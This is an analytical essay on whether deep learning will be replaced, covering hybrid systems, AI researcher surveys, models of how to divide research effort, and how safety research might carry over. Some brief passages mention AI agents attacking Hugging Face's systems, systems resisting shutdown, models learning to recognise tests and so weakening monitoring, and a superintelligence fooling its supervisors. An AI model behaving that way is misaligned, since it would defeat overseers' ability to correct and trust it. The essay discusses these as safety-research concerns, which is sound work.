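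One way to judge a component's importance is to remove it. Without a neural network, AlphaProof would have too many possible steps to search, and without Lean it could not check its proofs or learn from them. AlphaEvolve did worse in a test without evolution, where it restarted from the same program every time. The older methods are therefore important in both systems. A chatbot without its calculator can still do most of what it did before, so it is better described as "deep learning with tools" than as a hybrid.

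Safety depends more on which part decides the outcome than on what people call the whole system.

| System | What the network does | What the other part does | Which part decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Suggests steps | Lean applies the rules of logic | Lean |
| AlphaEvolve | Edits programs | An evaluator scores them | The evaluator |
| Amazon's automated reasoning checks | Writes an answer | A program tests it against written rules | The rules, within their subject |
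| Chatbot that can run code | Chooses what to run and how to use the result | A computer runs the code | The network |

If the network in AlphaProof generates nonsense, the worst outcome is a wasted search. A chatbot with access to symbolic tools, by contrast, can ignore the result of a calculation or run harmful code. The use of symbolic tools is therefore weak evidence that a system is easier to control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, used ordinary software throughout.

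### What AI researchers expected

The AAAI report included a survey of 475 people, of whom about 20% were students and two-thirds worked mainly in universities. In its most widely quoted result, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

Gizmodo attributes the report's doubts about the field's direction to a panel of hundreds of AI researchers. But probably far fewer than 475 people answered the question about general intelligence, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on embodied AI, which aims to build agents that learn by acting in the physical world. If the share was similar for general intelligence, the 76% represents between 110 and 200 people. They may have cared more about the subject than the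 other respondents did.

The same problem affects the figures on alternatives. Among those who answered the embodied AI questions, 35%, or about 50 people, considered artificial evolution a promising route to it. On reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level performance would require at least half the techniques to be symbolic. It is hard to know what they meant by half. AlphaProof, for example, has a neural network and a proof checker, and there is no obvious unit for measuring how much each contributes.

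The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers, most of them academics, did not expect scaling to be enough. It is weaker evidence about whether they were right, and they answered before March 2025.

### Candidates for the next approach

Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) wrote *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* for the Computing Community Consortium, an American group that helps set directions for computing research. They explain why any dominant approach can look final. Its supporters talk about what it can do, and its limits become visible later. Researchers are busy using it and have little time to ask what comes next, and its successor is often obvious only in hindsight.

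They propose six candidates, which they regard as possible but not necessarily likely. The last column below gives this analysis's own assessment.

| Candidate | Main idea | Would deep learning remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic AI | Join networks to logic and prior knowledge | Yes, as one part |
| Neuromorphic AI | Use chips built to work like nerve tissue | Perhaps, in a different form |
| Embodied AI | Learn by acting in the world or a realistic simulation | Probably |
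| Multi-agent AI | Have specialised agents work together | Yes, in current versions |
| Human-centred AI | Build in social understanding so that people and machines can work together | Probably |
| Quantum AI | Use quantum computers | Unclear |

The list does not include evolutionary computation. Most of the approaches on it could extend deep learning instead of replacing it, and multi-agent AI has already begun to do so. Jensen and colleagues contrast teams of agents with single language models, but by 2026 the agents in large teams were language models.

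They also note that every earlier approach gave way to another. That is a reason to doubt that deep learning is the last, but we can't predict from a handful of past changes when the next will come. By Cardon and colleagues' count of citations, symbolic AI led for more than 25 years, from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s. Deep learning has dominated for about 14 years.

Yann LeCun, who helped to create deep learning, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that people and animals learn mostly by watching and acting, and that text leaves out much of what they learn. He also argues that errors compound as an answer gets longer. If each word has a probability e of sending an answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of n words is right with probability (1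 − e)^n. With e = 0.001, that is 37% for 1,000 words and less than 1% for 5,000.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if a model can never recover from a mistake. Models that write out their reasoning often go back and fix errors, and they now complete tasks that require far more than 5,000 words. LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to answer, because success with text and code is weak evidence of how well models will handle it.

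LeCun's alternative is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. It would turn a scene into a more abstract description and predict how that changes, rather than predict every detail of a video, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A planner could then try out actions in the model and choose one whose predicted result best meets a stated objective. Gradient descent would still train the networks, so his success would end the convergence on language models but not on deep learning.

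### The same results, read two ways

Since the survey, language models have passed several tests that had looked far out of reach. People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, which are unfamiliar and come without instructions, but the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard supporting software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected version of the set.

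These gains are strong evidence against the view that current methods were about to stall, but they don't show that scaling alone was enough. Developers also changed how they trained models and what software surrounded them, as the gap between Astra's two scores illustrates. Whether those changes count as "scaling up current approaches" depends on how broadly one defines that phrase.

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace such disagreements to different ideas of what intelligence is. Realists think it is a single capacity that varies in degree between systems. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, with no common scale. Many researchers hold a view in between, often without saying so.

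| Evidence or question | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models do better on many tests | They are getting closer to general intelligence | They are getting better at those tests |
| A model fails at something easy for people | It needs more data, scale or engineering | It may be the wrong kind of system for the task |
| What kind of system to build | One general-purpose model | Specialised models |
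| The main risk | A system more intelligent than people | Different dangers in different settings |

A formula that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 brings out the disagreement. It defines the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ·V_μ

where V_μ is how well the agent does in environment μ and w_μ is how much that environment counts. Suppose a language model scores 0.98 in mathematics and 0.2 in a kitchen, while a household robot scores 0.1 and 0.9. If mathematics has a weight of 0.8 and the kitchen 0.2, the language model wins by 0.82 to 0.26. If we swap the weights, the robot wins by 0.74 to 0.36. A realist believes that some weights are the right ones. A pluralist thinks that the choice only reveals what the person who made it cares about.

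This explains why ARC-AGI-3 results have changed so few minds. A realist takes the jump from 0.5% to 62.7% as a sign of growing general ability, while a pluralist sees a developer getting better at a type of game. A realist, who thinks intelligence is one thing, also has reason to expect one method to win, whereas a pluralist would expect different methods to suit different problems.

Evidence could still help decide between the two views. Both sides could agree in advance on a broad set of tasks, including physical ones, that no developer has trained for. Pluralism would be hard to defend if one model did well on all of them without special software, and realism would be hard to defend if progress in one area kept failing to carry over to others.

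Pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If any way of coping with an environment counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties, such as how dangerous a system is, may then be more useful. That seems right for safety, since Hugging Face had to deal with the attack on its systems whether or not the agents were generally intelligent.

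### Safety work after a change of approach

A change of approach would affect some safety research more than others. The table compares a change to a different kind of deep network, such as LeCun's world models, with a more radical change to systems without deep networks. The entries are estimates because neither change has happened.

| Safety work | A different deep network | No deep network |
|---|---|---|
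| Tests of behaviour | Mostly survive | Mostly survive |
| Monitoring the chain of thought | Lost if the system does not reason in words | Lost, though the system might keep a readable record of its own |
| Interpretability | General techniques survive, but tools that produce words may not | Little survives |
| Training methods | Some survive | Little survives |
| Agent foundations | Survives | Survives |
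| Limits based on computing power | Survive if training still needs many chips | Depends on the hardware |

Tests of behaviour depend least on how a system works. To find out whether an AI can break into a computer, an evaluator can give it a target and watch, however the AI was built. Many current tests would need rewriting for a system that acts in the physical world instead of producing text, but the question and the scoring could stay the same. Verified limits on a system's actions also depend little on its design. The program that restricts the insulin pump would work just as well if a symbolic planner or an evolved controller requested the doses.

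Some interpretability methods depend more on a model's design than others. Researchers could still find directions in another network's internal vectors and remove them to see what changes. The Jacobian lens can be calculated for any network with derivatives, but it uses the language model's vocabulary to turn vectors into words. It would need more work for a world model trained on video, which would not have a vocabulary. For an expert system or an evolved circuit, researchers would need other tools, such as Clancey's study of MYCIN's rules or Thompson's method of disabling one cell at a time.

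The training methods that worked for Chen and colleagues all start from a language model that has already learned the concepts of honesty and privacy. Otherwise, a developer would have to teach it those concepts first. LeCun's design would partly bring back the older problem of a system pursuing its objective in ways nobody intended, because its planner pursues an objective that someone has to write. But investigators could look up that objective after something went wrong.

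Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and reason about itself. MIRI did much of the early work. The best-known idea behind it is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can rarely achieve the goal once it is off. AAAI calls such intermediate goals logical necessities for pursuing almost any objective. The argument doesn't depend on whether a system uses networks, rules or populations, so a change of approach would not make it obsolete. But its generality also makes it hard to test or turn into engineering instructions, which is a large part of why many safety researchers moved to working on existing systems.

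How well regulation based on computing power works will depend on how much hardware deep learning's successor needs. Neuromorphic chips could be a problem because they are small and use little power, which Jensen and colleagues describe as their main attraction. A government that counts data centres might miss powerful systems built from these chips.

### If AI comes to resemble the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has planned his research around a change of approach in AI. He expects artificial general intelligence to resemble the brain more than it resembles a language model. In his account, most of the brain learns from scratch during a person's life, building a model of the world and ways to plan with it. A smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by the genes. It provides drives such as hunger, pain and an interest in other people,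 which act as rewards for the part that learns.

Byrnes therefore sees the choice of built-in rewards as the central safety question. A language model acquires much of its behaviour by imitating people. A brain-like system's rewards would determine its goals, so it could learn just as much about people and still not care about them. He studies human social instincts partly in the hope that designers could give machines something similar.

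He also argues that such a system could need far less computing power than today's largest models, and that a small group might discover how to build one. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is evidence that this is physically possible but not that anyone is close to doing it. Language models have also advanced since he began this work, which gives more reason to expect that they will get there first. But if he is right, chain-of-thought monitoring and limits on large training runs would fail at the same time, and people might have little time to replace them.

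## How much research should go to alternatives?

Deep learning may be replaced by something else, or it may prove too hard to make safe. Both are reasons to work on other approaches now, but researchers who do so have less time for the approach that currently looks best. Philosophers and economists have built simple models of this choice.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, tells a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess at structures and build toy models of them. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so every chemist uses it. They never find the structure, because only guesswork would have found it. Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the community would have done better if its members had divided themselves between the two methods.

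Kitcher's real example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could be strong enough to move a continent. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their stubbornness, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

### A hundred researchers and two methods

Suppose that there are 100 chemists, of whom n use crystallography and m use guesswork. With invented numbers, the chances that each method finds the structure are

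crystallography: C = 0.6·(1 − e^(−n/20))
guesswork: G = 0.3·(1 − e^(−m/20))

Each method's chance of success rises quickly with the first few researchers and then levels off, at 0.6 for one method and 0.3 for the other, because a method may be unable to solve the problem however many people use it. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the community fails only when both do, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − C)·(1 − G).

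| Crystallography | Guesswork | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.596 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.641 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.667 |
| 72 | 28 | 0.678 |
| 63 | 37 | 0.682 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.674 |

The best split is about 63 people on crystallography and 37 on guesswork, even though crystallography is twice as promising. The hundredth crystallographer adds only about 0.0002 to the chance of success, while the first person to try guesswork adds almost thirty times as much. Putting ten people on guesswork captures more than half of the possible gain. Near the best split, the chance of success hardly changes, so for a problem like this, having somebody work on the alternative matters much more than having exactly the right number.

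### Working for credit

Personal ambition can lead the chemists to split up without anyone ordering them to. Kitcher imagines a community whose members care only about winning a prize, which goes to a random member of the group whose method succeeds. If all 100 use crystallography, each has a 0.6% chance of winning. The first to switch to guesswork has a 1.5% chance, so people keep switching until the odds are equal. This happens when 72 use crystallography and 28 use guesswork, which gives everyone about a 0.8% chance of winning. The community's chance of success is then 67.8%, close to the best possible.

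It still leaves too many people working on crystallography. The 72nd crystallographer raises that method's chance of success by less than 0.1 percentage points, so about nine-tenths of that person's expected credit would otherwise have gone to colleagues.

In science, credit usually goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), argues that this rule is especially good at dividing researchers efficiently. The division depends on how they share the credit. Suppose that only the winning group shares the prize, and that when both methods work, either is equally likely to succeed first. The chemists then split 80 to 20, with a 0.667 chance of success, which is much better than if everyone worked on crystallography but worse than in Kitcher's version. If they were instead rewarded for how much they raised the community's chance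 of success, they would split 63 to 37.

Kitcher also assumes that researchers know how many colleagues use each method and how likely each method is to work. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of his research, Michael Weisberg writes that he and Ryan Muldoon found that small changes to two assumptions can undo the conclusions of both Kitcher's and Strevens's models. This is a serious problem for the hope that ambition alone will divide AI researchers well, because nobody knows how likely each approach is to succeed, and benchmark scores are a poor guide.

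### Shared weaknesses and critical mass

The best split also depends on how the methods are related. Kitcher simplifies the mathematics by assuming that they cannot both succeed. For N researchers and methods that level off at p₁ and p₂, the best number on the more promising method is then

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

where k measures how quickly extra people help. With k = 1/20 and the numbers above, n is about 57. At the other extreme, guesswork might be able to work only in cases where crystallography can too.

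| How the methods are related | Everyone on crystallography | 63 to 37 | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| They succeed independently | 0.596 | 0.682 | 63 to 37 (0.682) |
| At most one can work | 0.596 | 0.827 | 57 to 43 (0.830) |
| Guesswork can work only if crystallography can | 0.596 | 0.585 | 100 to 0 (0.596) |

An alternative is most useful if it would work where the main approach fails. For example, if people abandon language models because nobody can verify what goals they have learned, another kind of deep network with the same problem would be a poor fallback, even if its design were very different.

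The discussion so far has assumed that the first few researchers are the most productive. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people. If a method needs s researchers to reach its full potential and has a fraction x of them, its chance of success is p·(3x² − 2x³). This chance rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as researchers join.

Suppose s is 30 for both methods. If everyone works on crystallography, the community's chance of success is 60%, and a split of 67 to 33 would raise it to 72%. But a chemist who switches alone cuts her chance of the prize from 0.6% to 0.1%, so nobody moves. If a laboratory of eight switches together, each member's chance rises to about 0.66%. Others then have a reason to follow, until the split reaches 67 to 33. Kitcher concludes that science may benefit from laboratory heads who can take their whole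 staff with them. A funder could have the same effect by paying for a complete group.

If each method needs all 100 people, however, dividing them is a mistake. An even split gives a 0.405 chance of success, while putting everyone on crystallography gives 0.6. Much of deep learning's progress has come from scale, so small grants to many rival approaches may achieve nothing. For the same reason, the failure of a small project is only weak evidence against its approach.

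### How quickly researchers should agree

Even a community that starts out divided may settle on one method too soon. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, studied how communication affects this risk. In models of this kind, each doctor chooses between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is slightly better, though nobody knows that yet. In every round, the doctors give their patients whichever drug they think is better, share the results with their contacts, and update their beliefs. If the new drug does badly by chance and everyone hears about it, they can all go back to the old drug and never learn that the new one is better, because nobody is using it any more.

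In Zollman's model, doctors arranged in a circle, each sharing results with only two neighbors, chose the better drug more often than doctors who all shared everything, but they took longer. Strong initial opinions had a similar benefit. Combining limited communication with strong opinions kept the doctors divided forever, so Zollman argues that the goal should be temporary diversity.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that less communication helps only if the problem is very hard. Zollman had set the new drug's success rate at 50.1%. With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients per round, the circle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points at a success rate of 51% and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger communities. At 50.1%, 100 fully connected doctors found the better drug 99.12% of the time,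 in an average of 20 rounds. In a circle, 100 doctors always found it but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

Rosenstock and colleagues think the need for temporary diversity holds up much better than the benefit of isolation. They prefer having some researchers keep testing an unpopular theory, or requiring more evidence to settle a question, because everyone can then still use all the data. Zollman's historical example is also in doubt. He blamed an influential 1954 study for doctors abandoning the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, but doctors seem to have largely given it up before then. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) points out that diversity does harm when it delays agreement on a successful theory.

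Keeping researchers from seeing each other's results seems unlikely to help most AI research, because the field is large and tests are quick. It is more likely to help research on how to control systems more capable than people, which has few researchers and little direct evidence. Even there, paying a few people to pursue ideas that most of their colleagues doubt seems better than keeping results secret.

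Researchers who all take advice from the same AI may also agree too soon. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated 100 research teams working on a problem with 20 either-or decisions, such as which animal to test a drug on. The value of each decision depended on several others. In each round, a team could copy a more successful neighbour, experiment with a decision it understood, or ask an AI tool about ten of the decisions. The tool recommended whatever the best team was currently doing.

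This advice reduced the diversity of the teams' approaches by 25% on average. It improved the final results when the ten decisions had little connection to the other ten and teams asked for advice in moderation. When the two sets were more closely connected, the advice helped little or not at all, and heavy use made results worse. A choice that works for the best team may be wrong for a team that has made different choices elsewhere. Teams that understood 15 of the 20 decisions often did better at first with the tool but worse in the end, because they stopped exploring too early.

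Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to recommend the choices of a random team from the top tenth, which helped only when the two sets of decisions were largely separate. The other was to recommend the single change that would most improve each team's own approach. This helped in a wider range of cases, but a real tool would need to know a lot about each team. The agents that Chen and colleagues used to automate alignment research may face a similar problem, because they also tended to settle on one idea.

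### Why companies neglect the fallback

In 2011 the economist Daron Acemoglu modelled the choice between improving the dominant technology and improving an alternative that people may need later. In his model, companies have too little reason to work on the alternative, because it earns nothing until people need it, and by then somebody else will probably have built on their work and will collect the profit.

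Suppose a need for the alternative arises at random about once a decade, and improvements to it appear about three times a decade. An invention then has a one in four chance of still being the best version when people need it. The inventor ignores most of the benefit to society and works on the dominant technology instead. Acemoglu thought researchers with unusual interests or beliefs could partly make up for this by working on the alternative even if it did not pay.

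The longer everyone improves one technology, the harder it is to switch to another. People learn the skills it needs and build equipment to suit it, which makes it still more attractive. Klinger and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where early military demand committed the industry to a reactor design less suitable for civilian use. Deep learning has specialised chips, software and a generation of trained researchers, so an equally good alternative could still fail to replace it.

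Acemoglu's argument supports public or charitable funding for alternatives. But it does not imply that every neglected approach deserves money, because companies also neglect ideas that will never work.

### A fallback can be dangerous

For AI safety, it helps to consider research on building AI separately from research on making it safe. The argument for pursuing several approaches to building AI is that people may need an alternative if deep learning turns out to be too opaque. They could not develop one on demand, since 26 years passed between the 1986 backpropagation paper and AlexNet.

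The case against researching alternatives is that one might succeed and produce powerful systems that current safety methods and rules do not fit. Researchers might then have less time to adapt than they have had with language models. This problem is hard to avoid, because developers will not switch to an alternative that performs much worse, and one that performs as well creates new risks.

Whether to fund research on alternatives depends on whether it is more likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that deep learning will lead to a disaster that a safer replacement could prevent. If a research programme has a 10% chance of producing such a replacement in time and getting developers to adopt it, it has a 2% chance of preventing the disaster. If it also has a 3% chance of causing an equally bad disaster, by producing a powerful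 system that nobody can control, it does more harm than good. If the 10% chance were 30% instead, the programme would have a 6% chance of preventing the disaster and would be worth funding.

The argument against new approaches is therefore strongest for those expected to increase capability with no particular safety advantage. It is weaker for systems designed to be verified, and weaker still for narrow ones such as the insulin pump's dose limiter. Researchers can also study a possible future approach without trying to build it, as Steven Byrnes does with brain-like AI.

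Diversity in safety research mostly avoids this danger, because a new way to inspect or test AI does not usually create a new kind of powerful system, though some researchers deliberately look for methods that make AI both safer and more capable. The main drawback of diversity is that it divides a small number of researchers among many approaches.

How serious this drawback is depends on whether research needs a critical mass. Suppose that 100 safety researchers can split equally among three or ten independent agendas, that each agenda has at most a 0.3 chance of success, and that one success is enough.

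| How extra people help | Three agendas | Ten agendas |
|---|---|---|
| The first few help most | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Each agenda needs 30 people | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Reading a misbehaving model's transcripts is probably closer to the top row, because one person can find something useful. Building a verification system for a power grid is closer to the bottom row.

### Where safety research goes now

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists papers and posts published between November 2024 and November 2025, sorted by research agenda. Its entries total 772, but some papers and posts appear under more than one agenda.

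| Area | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling models through training, data and monitoring | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations, including attacks on models to find flaws | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of several AIs, and whose values to follow | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | 13 | 2% |

About 79% of the entries are in the top three areas, which mostly concern models that exist today. Safety by construction includes guaranteed safe AI, Bengio's Scientist AI and Byrnes's work. One agenda under theory, with seven entries, is based on the worry that the usual methods for reading and steering a network's internal vectors would not work on AI that ran on very different hardware.

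Paper counts are a poor measure of effort. Arb Research, which produced the review, estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models' behaviour during and after training, the main work of the companies' post-training teams. Yet the review lists only 18 papers and posts on this in the table's top area. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* estimates that between 2 and 20 full-time researchers work on that agenda, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each agenda, and a reader from the company AE Studio pointed out that they had listed three of its outputs under nonexistent titles. Many such mistakes would not change the broad pattern, but small differences between areas mean little.

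The agendas also concentrate on certain problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* matches them to a list of 13 problems based on one Dalrymple published in 2023. It finds 29 agendas that address goals going wrong in unfamiliar situations, 26 that address a superintelligence fooling its supervisors, and 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values. Only three address the danger that somebody else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first. None addresses the worry that a plan good enough to prevent a catastrophe might be too complicated for people to check.

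This distribution makes sense if language models remain the most powerful systems, because people can test ideas on them now and help current users. If they do not, there will be little research on other approaches to draw on. The 79% is also less diverse than it looks, since monitoring, interpretability and evaluations could all become less effective if models stopped reasoning in words or learned to recognise tests.

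### Who pays, and how to tell if it is enough

Companies pay for most of the work on adjusting their own models. Charities and governments also support research on current systems. For example, Arb Research lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the MacArthur Foundation and the British and Canadian AI safety institutes among the funders of unlearning research.

Companies fund alternatives that help their neural networks, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve. Approaches that might replace those networks depend more on governments, charities and universities. One of the clearest examples is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, whose £59 million comes to roughly £16 million a year. That is about a thousandth of what Koch and Peterson estimate Google, Microsoft and Meta spent on AI research in 2022. There seems to be no public figure for total spending on alternatives.

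A small share of the money can still be enough. In the example with 100 chemists, the split is right when moving one more person to guesswork would no longer help. Funders cannot observe the chances of success directly, but they could give several groups much larger grants and see whether progress keeps pace. If it does, they have probably been spending too little. If groups with enough people and suitable chips achieve no more than small ones did, extra money would do more good elsewhere. Funders should decide in advance what counts as progress and include whether people can verify the resulting system, because a benchmark score alone would favour deep learning.

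Safety researchers could test whether they need more kinds of methods by having two teams audit the same model in different ways. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and the other finds 30. If the teams work independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, the estimated total is 40 × 30 divided by the number of flaws both teams found. If both found 24 of the same flaws, the estimated total is 50, of which the teams have found 46. If they found only six of the same flaws, the estimated total is 200, of which they have found 64.

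A small overlap is therefore a good reason to pay for more kinds of auditing. A large overlap is harder to interpret, because the teams may have found nearly every flaw or may have missed the same flaws. A funder could find out which by paying a third team to audit the model with a very different method. If the new team finds many flaws the others missed, the existing methods are too similar.
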